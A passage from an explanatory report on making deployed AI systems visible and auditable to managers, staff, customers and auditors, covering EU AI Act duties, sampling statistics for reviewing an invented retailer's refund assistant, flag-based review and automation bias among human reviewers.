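# Making AI deployments visible to managers, staff, customers and auditors

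## What does it mean for an AI system in use to be visible, and to whom?

An AI deployment is an AI system that an organisation uses in its work, together with the people and procedures around it. A bank that uses software to sort loan applications has one, and so does a shop whose chatbot deals with late parcels. A deployment is visible if the people it concerns can find out, in the ordinary course of business, what the system did and on what basis. Otherwise, someone has to piece these facts together after a complaint or a loss, from whatever records survive.

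The people concerned fall into four groups: managers who are responsible for the work, staff who do it alongside the system, customers whose requests the system handles, and internal or external auditors who check whether it followed its rules. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from treating these groups as a single audience.

The provider makes or supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. One company can be both. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund, as well as producing text. A case is one unit of work that the system handles from start to finish, such as a refund request or a benefit claim. An audit log is a record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the operator can check what happened. Most software also writes logs to help its engineers find faults, but these are often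 poor audit logs.

The numerical examples here use an invented retailer that receives 10,000 refund requests a month. An AI agent, the refund assistant, decides 9,000 of them, and people handle the rest. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and pays or refuses. We assume that 2% of its decisions are wrong, which is 180 a month, or about six a day. Some pay out money that the policy does not allow, and others refuse money that the customer is owed. A real retailer would not know its error rate until somebody had checked a fair sample of cases, so even this basic figure depends on the deployment being visible.

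### Explanation, monitoring, auditability, accountability

Suppose the assistant refuses a refund on a $240 coat. A demand for "transparency" about that refusal could mean several different things.

Visibility could mean an explanation of the model's inner workings, such as which parts of the customer's message or the order data made the model more likely to refuse the refund. It could also mean monitoring, where somebody watches the running system for signs of trouble, such as a jump in refusals. The retailer learns about overall patterns in its cases from monitoring, but may learn nothing about the refund for the coat. A deployment is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to judge compliance and responsibility. For the coat, that evidence would include the refund policy in force that day, the delivery date that the order system returned, and the name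 of anyone who approved the outcome. Accountability is a relation between people, in which somebody with standing to question the retailer does so and the answer has consequences.

Writers differ on how much accountability covers. For Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, it means determining whether the system complied with policy and assigning responsibility for violations. They hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which makes both tasks possible. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, use a broader definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In his definition, an actor owes an account to a forum (a court, a regulator, professional peers, the public) that can discuss the account and impose consequences. The broader definition fits the example of the coat better, because proving that the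 refusal broke the policy does not by itself get the customer her money. Accountability in either sense requires that the evidence already exist.

Much research has gone into explaining how models reach decisions, but Cobbe and colleagues think explanation is a poor foundation for accountability. Problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose someone chose for it or in the assumptions of the people using it. If an employee loaded last year's returns policy into the assistant, a perfect explanation of the model would show only that it applied that policy correctly. Explanations can also leave the customer to understand and dispute a machine learning system that she had no real choice about dealing with.

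Their alternative comes from English administrative law, which courts use to review the decisions of public authorities. Human decision-makers are opaque too, and have no general duty to give reasons, but courts can still review their decisions by examining the process. They ask whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, whether the facts were accurate, and whether there was even an appearance of bias. A reviewer can ask much the same questions about an automated process by examining the factors its designers selected, the training data, the data used in the particular decision, and the output.

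The argument is weakest where a model uses a proxy, a harmless-looking input such as a postcode that stands in for something the decision should ignore. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge this. A list of inputs would not reveal the problem, so somebody would also have to test how the model behaves across many cases. But the explanation for ordinary refund errors (wrong policy, wrong date, missing approval) is in the process record.

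### Reviewability and traceability

Cobbe and colleagues call a process "reviewable" if the organisation keeps the records that a review would need at every stage, from commissioning the system and building the model to making decisions and investigating them afterwards. They mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights. A deployer that wants its system to be reviewable therefore needs to commission it under a contract that lets the deployer audit the supplier or compel it to provide information. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people in charge aren't hiding anything but never think to record who decided what.

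They do not recommend recording everything, because indiscriminate records raise privacy and surveillance concerns and can make the relevant facts hard to find. They judge information by whether it is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the person asking.

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability*, published the same year (2021), takes up the related idea of traceability, which requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, so that mechanical records connect to the goals of governance. Everyday practice is narrower. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering, quotes an international standard that defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish relationships among things such as requirements, system elements and tasks, and observes that organisations approximate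 it with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers. A ticket key can link the refused coat refund to a policy file, but it won't show why the retailer let an AI agent refuse refunds without a person, or who approved that. Kroll's definition would cover both.

Lack of supervision matters more with AI agents than it did when software mostly gave advice. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an agent is useful because nobody watches each step. The checking that a watching person would have done must instead be built into the permissions the agent holds, the points at which it must stop, the records it leaves, and the means of repair. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox. They think constant approval prompts would not resolve it, because people tire of them and click through.

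### What each audience needs

A manager needs to see patterns across cases, such as forty wrongly refused refunds for the same range of coats, all since a policy change. A single wrong refusal gives her much less to act on. She also needs the power to stop the assistant from deciding coat refunds, reopen the forty cases and correct the instruction. Otherwise, she can only watch the errors accumulate on a dashboard. A person checking cases will still miss some of the mistakes in them.

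The colleague who answers the coat buyer's call has a narrower need, which is to know what the AI did in the case and what a person did. He needs to see who judged the photograph of the torn lining and who wrote the refusal email. If he sees only the assistant's own summary, he takes on the assistant's mistakes, a problem Shi and DiFranzo warn of when an agent passes its work to a human.

The customer needs to know that an AI system handled her request, and she needs a reason based on the refund policy and a person who can change the outcome. She has little use for an explanation of how the model works. It also helps her to know whether a refusal is final or still under review. People who never wrote to the assistant can have the same needs. If the customer's brother paid for the coat, the refund decision affects him too, but he has no chat history to refer to.

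Auditors need the rule that applied when the system acted, the versions of the model and its instructions, the approvals, and evidence that nobody has altered the record since. *Auditable Agents* groups these requirements into five dimensions, from whether the actions can be recovered to whether the evidence is intact.

The raw log of the coat case would hold the customer's message, the full text of the assistant's instructions, a query to the order system and the data that came back, timestamps, and perhaps a failed call and a retry. Engineers designed the log for reproducing faults, and it may be complete for that purpose. But the manager would have to read thousands of such logs to notice a pattern, and the man on the phone has only a minute or so to read one. The customer could not follow it, and the retailer could not safely send it to her because it may contain internal fraud checks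 or another person's details. The auditor is the most likely to read it, but even she may find the refusal there without finding which version of the policy the assistant was using.

As a remedy, Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each role its own view, drawn from a common record and tied to the same action identifier. A refund case usually contains several actions (a lookup, a decision, a payment or refusal, an email), so it is more practical to use one case identifier that covers them all. The same number then appears on the manager's chart, the colleague's screen, the customer's email and the auditor's file. When the customer reads it out over the phone, the colleague can open the right case, and an auditor can later compare the reason given in the email with the data the assistant had. Without the shared number, the four accounts can become inconsistent, and nobody will notice until there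 is a dispute.

The payment and mail systems must also keep the identifier with the case, or their records can't be linked to the earlier ones. The identifier only links existing records, so it can't make up for an approval that nobody recorded.

### How much the public record shows

Shi and DiFranzo also tried to measure how much of this an outsider can see. They examined 63 public documents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether a given function was clearly present in each document.

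The documents were clearer about what an agent can do and what it did than about how to stop or correct it. Tool mediation (the tools and outside systems through which the agent acts) was clear in 40 of the 63 documents, and monitoring traces were clear in 37. Checkpoint placement (a pause or review before a consequential action) was clear in 6, and validator independence (a checker separate from the component that acted) in 4. Only 2 clearly described recovery, a way to undo or make good an effect in the outside world. Only 1 clearly described contestability, a route by which a person can challenge an action and obtain review, and it concerned the design of contestable AI in general, not a running agent.

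The coding was strict, so a retry did not count as recovery, and a feedback form with no review behind it did not count as contestability. As a result, many documents were coded as "partial", including 40 for checkpoints and 38 for recovery. They mentioned human review or rollback but did not specify when the review happens or which effects the rollback can undo.

The study has serious limits, most of them stated in the paper. Its sample consists of public documents chosen for their detail about running systems, so it cannot show how often real deployments have these controls or whether the controls work. One person did the primary coding, with no independent second coder. The contrast also comes partly from how the documents were selected. A document entered the sample only if it exposed at least one mechanism mediating between the model and the outside world, which favours a high count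 for tool mediation. A research paper about a coding benchmark has no customers who could appeal, which lowers the count for appeals. The pattern was similar in the small group of 17 other sources, where 11 had tool mediation, 9 had traces, and no more than 1 had each of the remaining four functions.

A retailer choosing a refund assistant should not count on published material to explain at what point the product pauses before paying a refund, or how a customer's dispute is added to the record of her case. The retailer will have to ask the supplier, preferably before signing a contract.

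### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns different legal duties to providers and deployers, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as developers and users of AI systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

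The Act divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers, according to Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters*. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious, and this is the duty most customers will notice. Providers must also mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also generally label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control. For high-risk systems, a legal category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the Act also makes the provider responsible for automatic logging, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language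 Models* (2026).

A retailer may itself be responsible for telling customers about the assistant, even if a supplier provides it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) interprets the provider's transparency duties as applying to any organisation that puts its own name and trade mark on a chatbot, and most retailers would do that.

The dates below come from Data Protection Report and from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

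| Date | What applies | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | Providers and deployers |
| 2 February 2025 | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation, copyright policy and training-content summary for general-purpose models | Providers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 | Providers and deployers, each with their own |
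| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Providers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (Annex III) | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I) | Providers and deployers |

The two sources disagree on which systems get the grace period for marking. Data Protection Report includes those that reach the market before 2 December 2026, while Legal 500 cites the new Article 111(4) for a cut-off of 2 August 2026, which is the safer date to plan around.

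Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* reports that the Article 50 duties apply to AI systems of every risk class, and that breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice a member state can't enforce the duties until it has set up its authority.

Legal 500's list of high-risk areas does not include refund decisions. If refund decisions are not high-risk, the Act requires the retailer to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system and to support its staff's AI literacy, but the Act's logging rules for high-risk systems do not apply to the refund assistant. The retailer would then be free to decide whether to have the case identifier, the manager's view and the auditor's file, unless another law or a contract requires them.

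A tool that the same retailer used to screen job applicants would count as high-risk, because Annex III covers recruitment. A high-risk system already in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities follow a separate rule. The dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards appear, so Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

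## Which cases should a manager review, and how many?

In a case review, a person examines a case that the AI handled, before or after the outcome takes effect. The manager of the refund assistant cannot read 9,000 cases a month, so she has to pick some, and how she picks them determines which mistakes she can find.

### Ways to choose cases

Under prior approval, the assistant prepares a decision and the software holds it until a person accepts or rejects it. The retailer might require approval for every refund over $200. That is a checkable rule, meaning that software can apply it mechanically from recorded fields. Prior approval suits actions that are hard to undo, because a person can stop an error before it does harm. However, the manager learns nothing about cases outside the rule. The $200 rule protects the retailer's money, but it would not have helped the customer with the $240 coat,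 because the assistant refused her refund and there was no payment to approve.

In flag-based review, the system marks the cases that a person should look at. It usually gives each answer a confidence score, meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right, and sends every case below some threshold to a person. The manager sees the doubtful cases, often before any money moves, but not the wrong answers that received high confidence scores.

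In random sampling, software picks some of the finished cases, with every case equally likely to be chosen, and the manager checks those. This is the only arrangement that gives her a fair estimate of the overall error rate, including errors nobody suspected. It comes too late to prevent errors, though the retailer can still reopen the cases, and it seldom finds rare ones.

A manager can also review cases that led to a complaint or were later reversed, such as when a colleague overturns a refusal or a bank claws back a payment. This evidence comes from outside the system and doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence. But people complain about refusals and rarely about receiving money they weren't owed. If half of the assistant's 180 monthly errors are wrong payments, complaints will reveal almost none of those 90. Some customers who are wrongly refused will also give up without complaining,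 so the manager can't estimate the error rate from the number of complaints.

### What 20 real deployments do

*Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) describes Fabric, a public repository of AI systems in active use. To build it, the researchers interviewed people who develop, deploy or maintain such systems and drew a diagram of each workflow with them. They then sorted the first 20 deployments by how much a person can affect the final output.

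| Level of human oversight | Deployments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: the AI's output is final | 4 | A tool that blurs people in street photographs |
| Conditionally autonomous: the AI's output is final unless a check sends the case to a person | 4 | Motor insurance claims |
| Human-approved: a person accepts or rejects the output | 5 | Loan applications |
| Human-led: a person may use the output in a larger piece of work | 7 | Chest X-rays |

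The insurer combines flagging with appeals. Complex claims go straight to staff. The AI system assesses simple claims and can deny one on its own if its confidence is high enough, while a claims analyst decides the rest. Only denials are issued without human review, so the system's unreviewed mistakes harm the customer. The only later check in the repository's description is the customer's right to appeal. The lender uses prior approval. The AI system makes a recommendation, and the number of credit officers who must review it depends partly on the size of the loan.

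Twelve of the 20 deployments fall into the two levels with the most human involvement, but this overstates how much review staff do. Two of the "human-led" systems are public-service chatbots, where the human is a member of the public who can keep chatting or ask for an employee. The labels can also understate staff review. A mental health intake tool counts as autonomous although a healthcare provider goes through its report with the patient.

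None of the 20 descriptions lists a regular random sample of finished decisions. The nearest equivalents are monitoring of the X-ray tool and a call centre's voice assistant after deployment, and periodic review of a clinical triage tool's logic. The interviewers did not ask about sampling directly, so some of these organisations may do it. Jorgensen and colleagues recruited through their own networks, could not verify what practitioners told them, and did not test whether any of the controls work. Fabric is good evidence that an arrangement exists somewhere, but not of how common it is.

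### How many random cases are enough?

The answer depends on how rare the error is, and hardly at all on how many cases the assistant handles. Suppose that a share *p* of its decisions is wrong and that the manager checks a random sample of *n* cases. Any one case is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that she meets at least one error is therefore

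1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the assistant's error rate of 2%, a sample of 150 cases has a 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%, chance of including at least one error. A serious error that happens once in 1,000 cases, such as paying a refund into a stranger's account, occurs nine times a month. The chance that the same sample includes one of these is 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14%, so the manager would see none of them in about six months out of seven.

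These figures hold only if she recognises every error she sees. If she misses half of them, her chance of finding an ordinary error in 150 cases drops from 95% to 78%.

Sample sizes don't transfer well from one setting to another. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for testing whether research staff understand the work AI systems do for them, correctly calculates that 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance of detecting at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%. Reviewing 17 refund cases with a 2% error rate would give a 29% chance of finding at least one error.

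Measuring the error rate also takes many more cases than finding an error. At a 2% error rate, 150 cases will contain three errors on average. A manager who finds exactly three can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is between about 0.4% and 5.7%, or from about 40 to more than 500 wrong decisions a month. To estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point, she needs about 750 cases.

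### What a clean sample means

If the manager checks *n* cases and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit for the true error rate is about 3/*n*, or 2% for 150 cases. Medical researchers use this shortcut, called the rule of three, when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect.

The rule follows from the formula above. A clean sample has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The approximation holds for samples of more than 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers.

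If the manager reviews 150 cases and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 2%, which is also the assistant's real error rate. The manager could therefore find no errors in the sample in a month when the assistant made 180 wrong decisions.

| Random cases reviewed | Chance of meeting a 2% error | Chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 error | Upper limit on the error rate if the sample is clean |
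|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5% | 6% |
| 150 | 95% | 14% | 2% |
| 500 | over 99% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 95% | 0.1% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit, which is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The formula also works at other confidence levels, and a manager can solve it for *n* to choose her sample size in advance. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small sample had no adverse events. According to the medical guide, it also matters how thorough the search was. The same is true of refunds, because a reviewer who hurries will miss errors and produce clean samples too.

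### Finding rare, serious errors

The manager would have to read about 3,000 cases, a third of everything the assistant decides in a month, to be 95% sure of finding at least one of the nine payments to strangers. She could read fewer cases with stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups and sampling the risky groups more heavily. Suppose that 300 refunds a month go to a different account from the one that paid, and that all nine payments to strangers are among them. The error rate in that group is 3%, so reading 100 of those refunds is enough for a 95% chance of finding an error.

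This saves work only if she has guessed correctly where the errors are. If some payments to strangers happen another way, such as through a mistaken change to the customer's stored account, she could find no errors in this group and still miss those payments. She therefore also has to keep reviewing the ordinary random sample. *Comprehension Audits* recommends a similar mixture, choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling so that trends are meaningful, and others for importance, novelty or signs that nobody has reviewed the work.

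Results from a stratified sample need weighting. Say the manager finds 10 errors of any kind in 100 cases from the risky group and 3 errors in 150 cases from the other 8,700. The raw error rate is 5.2%, but weighting each group's rate by its share of the month's work gives an estimate of 2.3%. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used the same method on 19,405 publications classified by an automated pipeline. A human reviewer checked 1,000 of them, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set. They then used the error rates to correct one group of the pipeline's counts, reducing it to about 42% of the original figure.

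Once the retailer can name the feature that makes a case dangerous, it may be able to review every case with that feature instead of a sample. Three hundred refunds a month to unfamiliar accounts is about ten a day, so a person could approve each one before the money is sent. The retailer would then use sampling to look for errors that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why flagged cases alone mislead

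Reviewing doubtful cases can be a good use of people's time. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested a scoring component that rates each answer. With the threshold set so that automated answers were 95% accurate, the system handled 62.1% of the answers without review. Of the answers sent for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Reviewers reading the other 38% would have seen about five in every six errors, and the rest came to about 3% of all answers. The quality of the score mattered a great deal, since methods that relied on prompting could automate almost nothing at high accuracy targets.

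The queue can mislead a manager who treats it as representative of all cases. Suppose the refund assistant handles 9,000 cases a month and flags 900, which contain 90 of its 180 errors. The error rate in the queue is 10%, five times the overall rate of 2%. The other 8,100 cases also contain 90 errors, but she couldn't tell from the queue whether the number was 90, 9 or 900. Cases are flagged based on the assistant's own confidence. If it were using last year's returns policy, it might be fully confident in wrong answers, and the queue would look normal while errors built up in cases that nobody reads.

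*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted how often chatbots gave a wrong answer to a legal case while rating their own confidence at 9 out of 10 or higher. This happened in 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2. If a person had reviewed only the answers with scores below 9, they would have missed all of these errors.

A retailer's queue may also grow or shrink after a change of model, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decisions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when language models hand a task to a person, found that most of them misjudge their own accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident in nearly every condition, while GPT-5-mini was underconfident in most. The accuracy level at which a model stopped handing tasks over also varied widely, and had little to do with the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

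Changing the setup of a single model can have the same effect. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with topics that human coders had already assigned. Yorke tested eight configurations that differed in ways an organisation might reasonably choose, such as whether the prompt included examples or told the model to reason step by step. Each answer's score was the highest probability that the model gave to any valid topic code at one point in its output. All eight configurations used the same review rule, which flagged every answer that scored below 0.99.

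The configurations were about equally accurate, at between 68.2% and 70.3%, but the share of flagged answers ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

| Configuration | Answers flagged | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

In the default configuration, the flagged answers were weaker than the rest. These percentages imply that someone reviewing them would have seen roughly 240 of about 365 errors. With step-by-step reasoning, the reviewer would have had only 11 flagged answers to read and would have seen about 6 of nearly 380 errors, yet the short queue would have made the system appear to be doing well.

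Yorke lists several limits. The routing was hypothetical and no reviewers took part. When a model reasons before it answers, the score may come from a point before the final answer and so not measure confidence in that answer. The experiment covers one task and one model, and the human coders may be wrong about some questions. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, but it does show how easily a plausible threshold can stop working. A manager who reads only flagged cases has no way to notice when this happens.

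A manager who reviews only the cases where versions of the same model disagree can miss cases where they all differ from the human coders. All eight configurations gave the same topic for 908 questions, but the human coders gave a different answer for 191 of them.

Randomly checking the unflagged cases does help. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a person reviews every case below the threshold and, with a small fixed probability, each case above it. If that probability is one in twenty, each error found by a spot check counts as twenty in the estimate of total errors among the unflagged cases. The retailer would check about 405 of its 8,100 unflagged cases, find four or five errors on average, and estimate the total at around 90. An error found by a spot check also raises the threshold sharply, so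 that people review more cases, while an error among the flagged cases lowers it slightly.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review will settle near a target the user chooses, however poor the confidence scores are. But the guarantee becomes useful only as errors accumulate. With a spot-check rate of one in twenty, one term of their bound alone lets the share miss its target by 20 divided by the number of errors so far. With 180 errors a month, that allows a miss of 11 percentage points after one month and about one point after a year. With nine serious errors a month, it allows over 200 points after the first month, so the bound guarantees nothing at that stage. The proof also assumes that the reviewer is always right. In the two tests on screening unsafe chatbot responses, the error rates were 21% and 30%, far above the retailer's 2%.

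### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

If the manager reads the assistant's answer before judging the case herself, her agreement is weak evidence that the answer was right. People tend to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves, which psychologists call automation bias. A simple precaution is to have her decide the case before she sees what the assistant did.

Some organisations and researchers already work this way. In Fabric's chest X-ray deployment, the radiologist looks at the original image first, then at the version with the AI's markings. The reviewer in *Governance by Evidence* saw neither the AI's labels nor its reasons. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), a study of decisions made under written rules, three reviewers each examined 400 pairs of cases. They saw the rule and the evidence, but not the models' judgements or each other's answers.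 They then settled their disagreements by referring to the text, and recorded their reasons. These examples show that people can review cases before seeing the AI's answer, but not how many more errors they catch by doing so.

A review screen for the refund assistant could have three stages.

| Stage | What the screen shows | What the reviewer enters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The customer's message and photographs, the order data the assistant received, and the refund policy in force that day | Pay, refuse or cannot tell, and the clause she relied on |
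| Compare | The assistant's decision, the policy version it used, its confidence score and the email it sent | Agree or disagree, with a reason code |
| Act | Other cases with the same product, policy version or reason code | Let the decision stand, reverse it, or refer the problem to whoever can fix it |

The policy in the first stage should come from the retailer's policy file, not from the assistant's instructions. Otherwise, if those instructions still contain last year's policy, the reviewer will apply it too and agree with the assistant's decision. She also needs a link to the order system, because the assistant may have received wrong data.

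The screen has to show the stored decision, not a fresh run of the same case, because a rerun might produce a correct answer that the customer never got. When Yorke repeated the default configuration five times, 5.4% of the questions received a different topic at least once.

Reason codes should name causes that someone can fix, such as the wrong policy version, wrong order data, a misread message, a missing approval, or a policy that is correct but unclear. A short list works better than a free-text box because the manager can count how often each cause occurs. She can keep a comment field for cases that fit none of the codes.

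The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, covers the procedure around such a screen. The ICO expects an organisation to document its sampling method and sample size, set a target accuracy and a tolerance, and log every override with the reasons for it. Reviewers need training, a manageable caseload, and enough independence and standing to influence senior decisions. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check whether they are really exercising judgement.

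Yorke mentions a UK government testing framework whose example tolerance is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A refund assistant could meet that standard and still make nearly 1,800 wrong decisions a month.

### From repeated errors to a change in the system

A random sample of 150 cases out of 9,000 has only about an even chance of including any of the forty wrongly refused coat refunds, and about one chance in seven of including two or more. A manager who looks for a pattern in the random sample alone will usually miss it, so she has to pool the reason codes from all her sources: approvals, flagged cases, the random sample, complaints and reversals.

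If a confirmed error has a cause that could affect other cases, such as a misworded policy, she should also search for those cases without waiting for a second example. Each case is stored with its product and policy version, so she can find every coat refusal since the policy changed and read them together.

If they share the fault, she has staff handle coat refunds for the time being. The ICO recommends agreeing on such a fallback beforehand, including how long it can last while developers fix the system. The retailer then runs the corrected assistant on the forty cases and pays the customers it owes. The ICO also expects a way to re-review or overturn the decisions of an individual reviewer whose judgements were unsound.

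After the correction, the manager starts a new sample and draws extra coat cases for the first month. The earlier clean results came from a version of the assistant that the retailer no longer runs, and even a small change to a prompt can alter both the answers and the scores used to select cases for her review.

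## Do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of the mistakes, but the share varies so much between tasks that an organisation has to measure its own. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Law students who checked debt-collection cases with an AI assistant caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If people reviewed all 9,000 of the refund assistant's monthly decisions, some of its 180 errors would still get through, and the retailer couldn't tell how many from the number of reviews.

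### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. She might uphold a refusal to refund a coat because the assistant wrote that it came back late, although the courier's record on the same screen shows that it arrived in time. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem, such as a payment to a stranger's account, because the system did not flag it.

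Research on how people use automated advice predates today's AI systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues to show that automated aids may change the kinds of errors people make without reducing the total. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people predicted the risk that criminal defendants would reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a survey of AI in judicial decisions, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's advice did better than a control group but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. On balance, then, their departures from the algorithm's advice made their predictions worse.

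Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with deliberately wrong AI suggestions in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers did better, but their rate still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

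Wrong advice may mislead reviewers even when they think a person wrote it. In a related experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. A reviewer who reads a colleague's decision before judging a refund may therefore run much the same risk as one who reads the assistant's.

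### Effort, time and order of presentation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A refund screen that lets reviewers agree with one click, but requires a policy clause and a reason code to disagree, would encourage them to agree. The retailer can avoid this by asking for the clause whether they agree or disagree.

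Heavy caseloads and short deadlines probably have a similar effect, but the evidence is less direct. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a debt-collection case. In a random sample of 92 such cases, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements that the researchers audited. Law students working without AI had up to ten minutes per case and correctly rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects. The extra time may explain the difference, but the students also had an explicit checklist.

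Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Military Academy cadets and members of the general public gave an initial answer before they received advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the public at a rate of 3.9%. These rates are low compared with the radiologists' results, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to the order of presentation.

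Explanations are a less dependable remedy. They can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. On a refund screen, a reviewer could check a refusal more easily with a link to the courier's delivery record than with a well-written paragraph on why the refusal was fair, which contains nothing to check.

### Law students with an AI assistant

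A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks such cases against seven requirements, including whether the debt is too old to sue over. It marks each requirement as satisfied or not, and cites the passages in the court file it relied on. The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, and the analysis compares 204 evaluations in each branch.

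The accuracy figures below are averages of the published results for the seven requirements, and the counts follow from the published rates.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| Average time per requirement | about 49 seconds | about 37 seconds |
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Valid cases wrongly rejected over the date of last payment, out of 172 | 42 | 23 |

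The assistant alone averaged about 93% accuracy, and the students who used it were slightly more accurate than either the assistant or the students working without it. Most of the gain in defects found came from a single requirement, that the plaintiff must not ask for more than the original complaint did, which accounted for six of the eight extra defects. The students found 12 of the 19 faulty debtor addresses with the assistant and 13 without it.

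Students using the assistant corrected most of its mistakes. But students working alone tended to judge more of those cases correctly, so some assisted students probably accepted a wrong recommendation they would have avoided without help. The differences were small, and the benefit of following correct recommendations outweighed them.

Gains were largest for requirements that involve searching many pages for a specific fact. With a citation, the reviewer can go straight to the fact and check it faster than she could have found it. But the students were new to the task and used the assistant for only one session. After months of mostly correct recommendations, they might have stopped opening the citations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

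### Graders who did the work again

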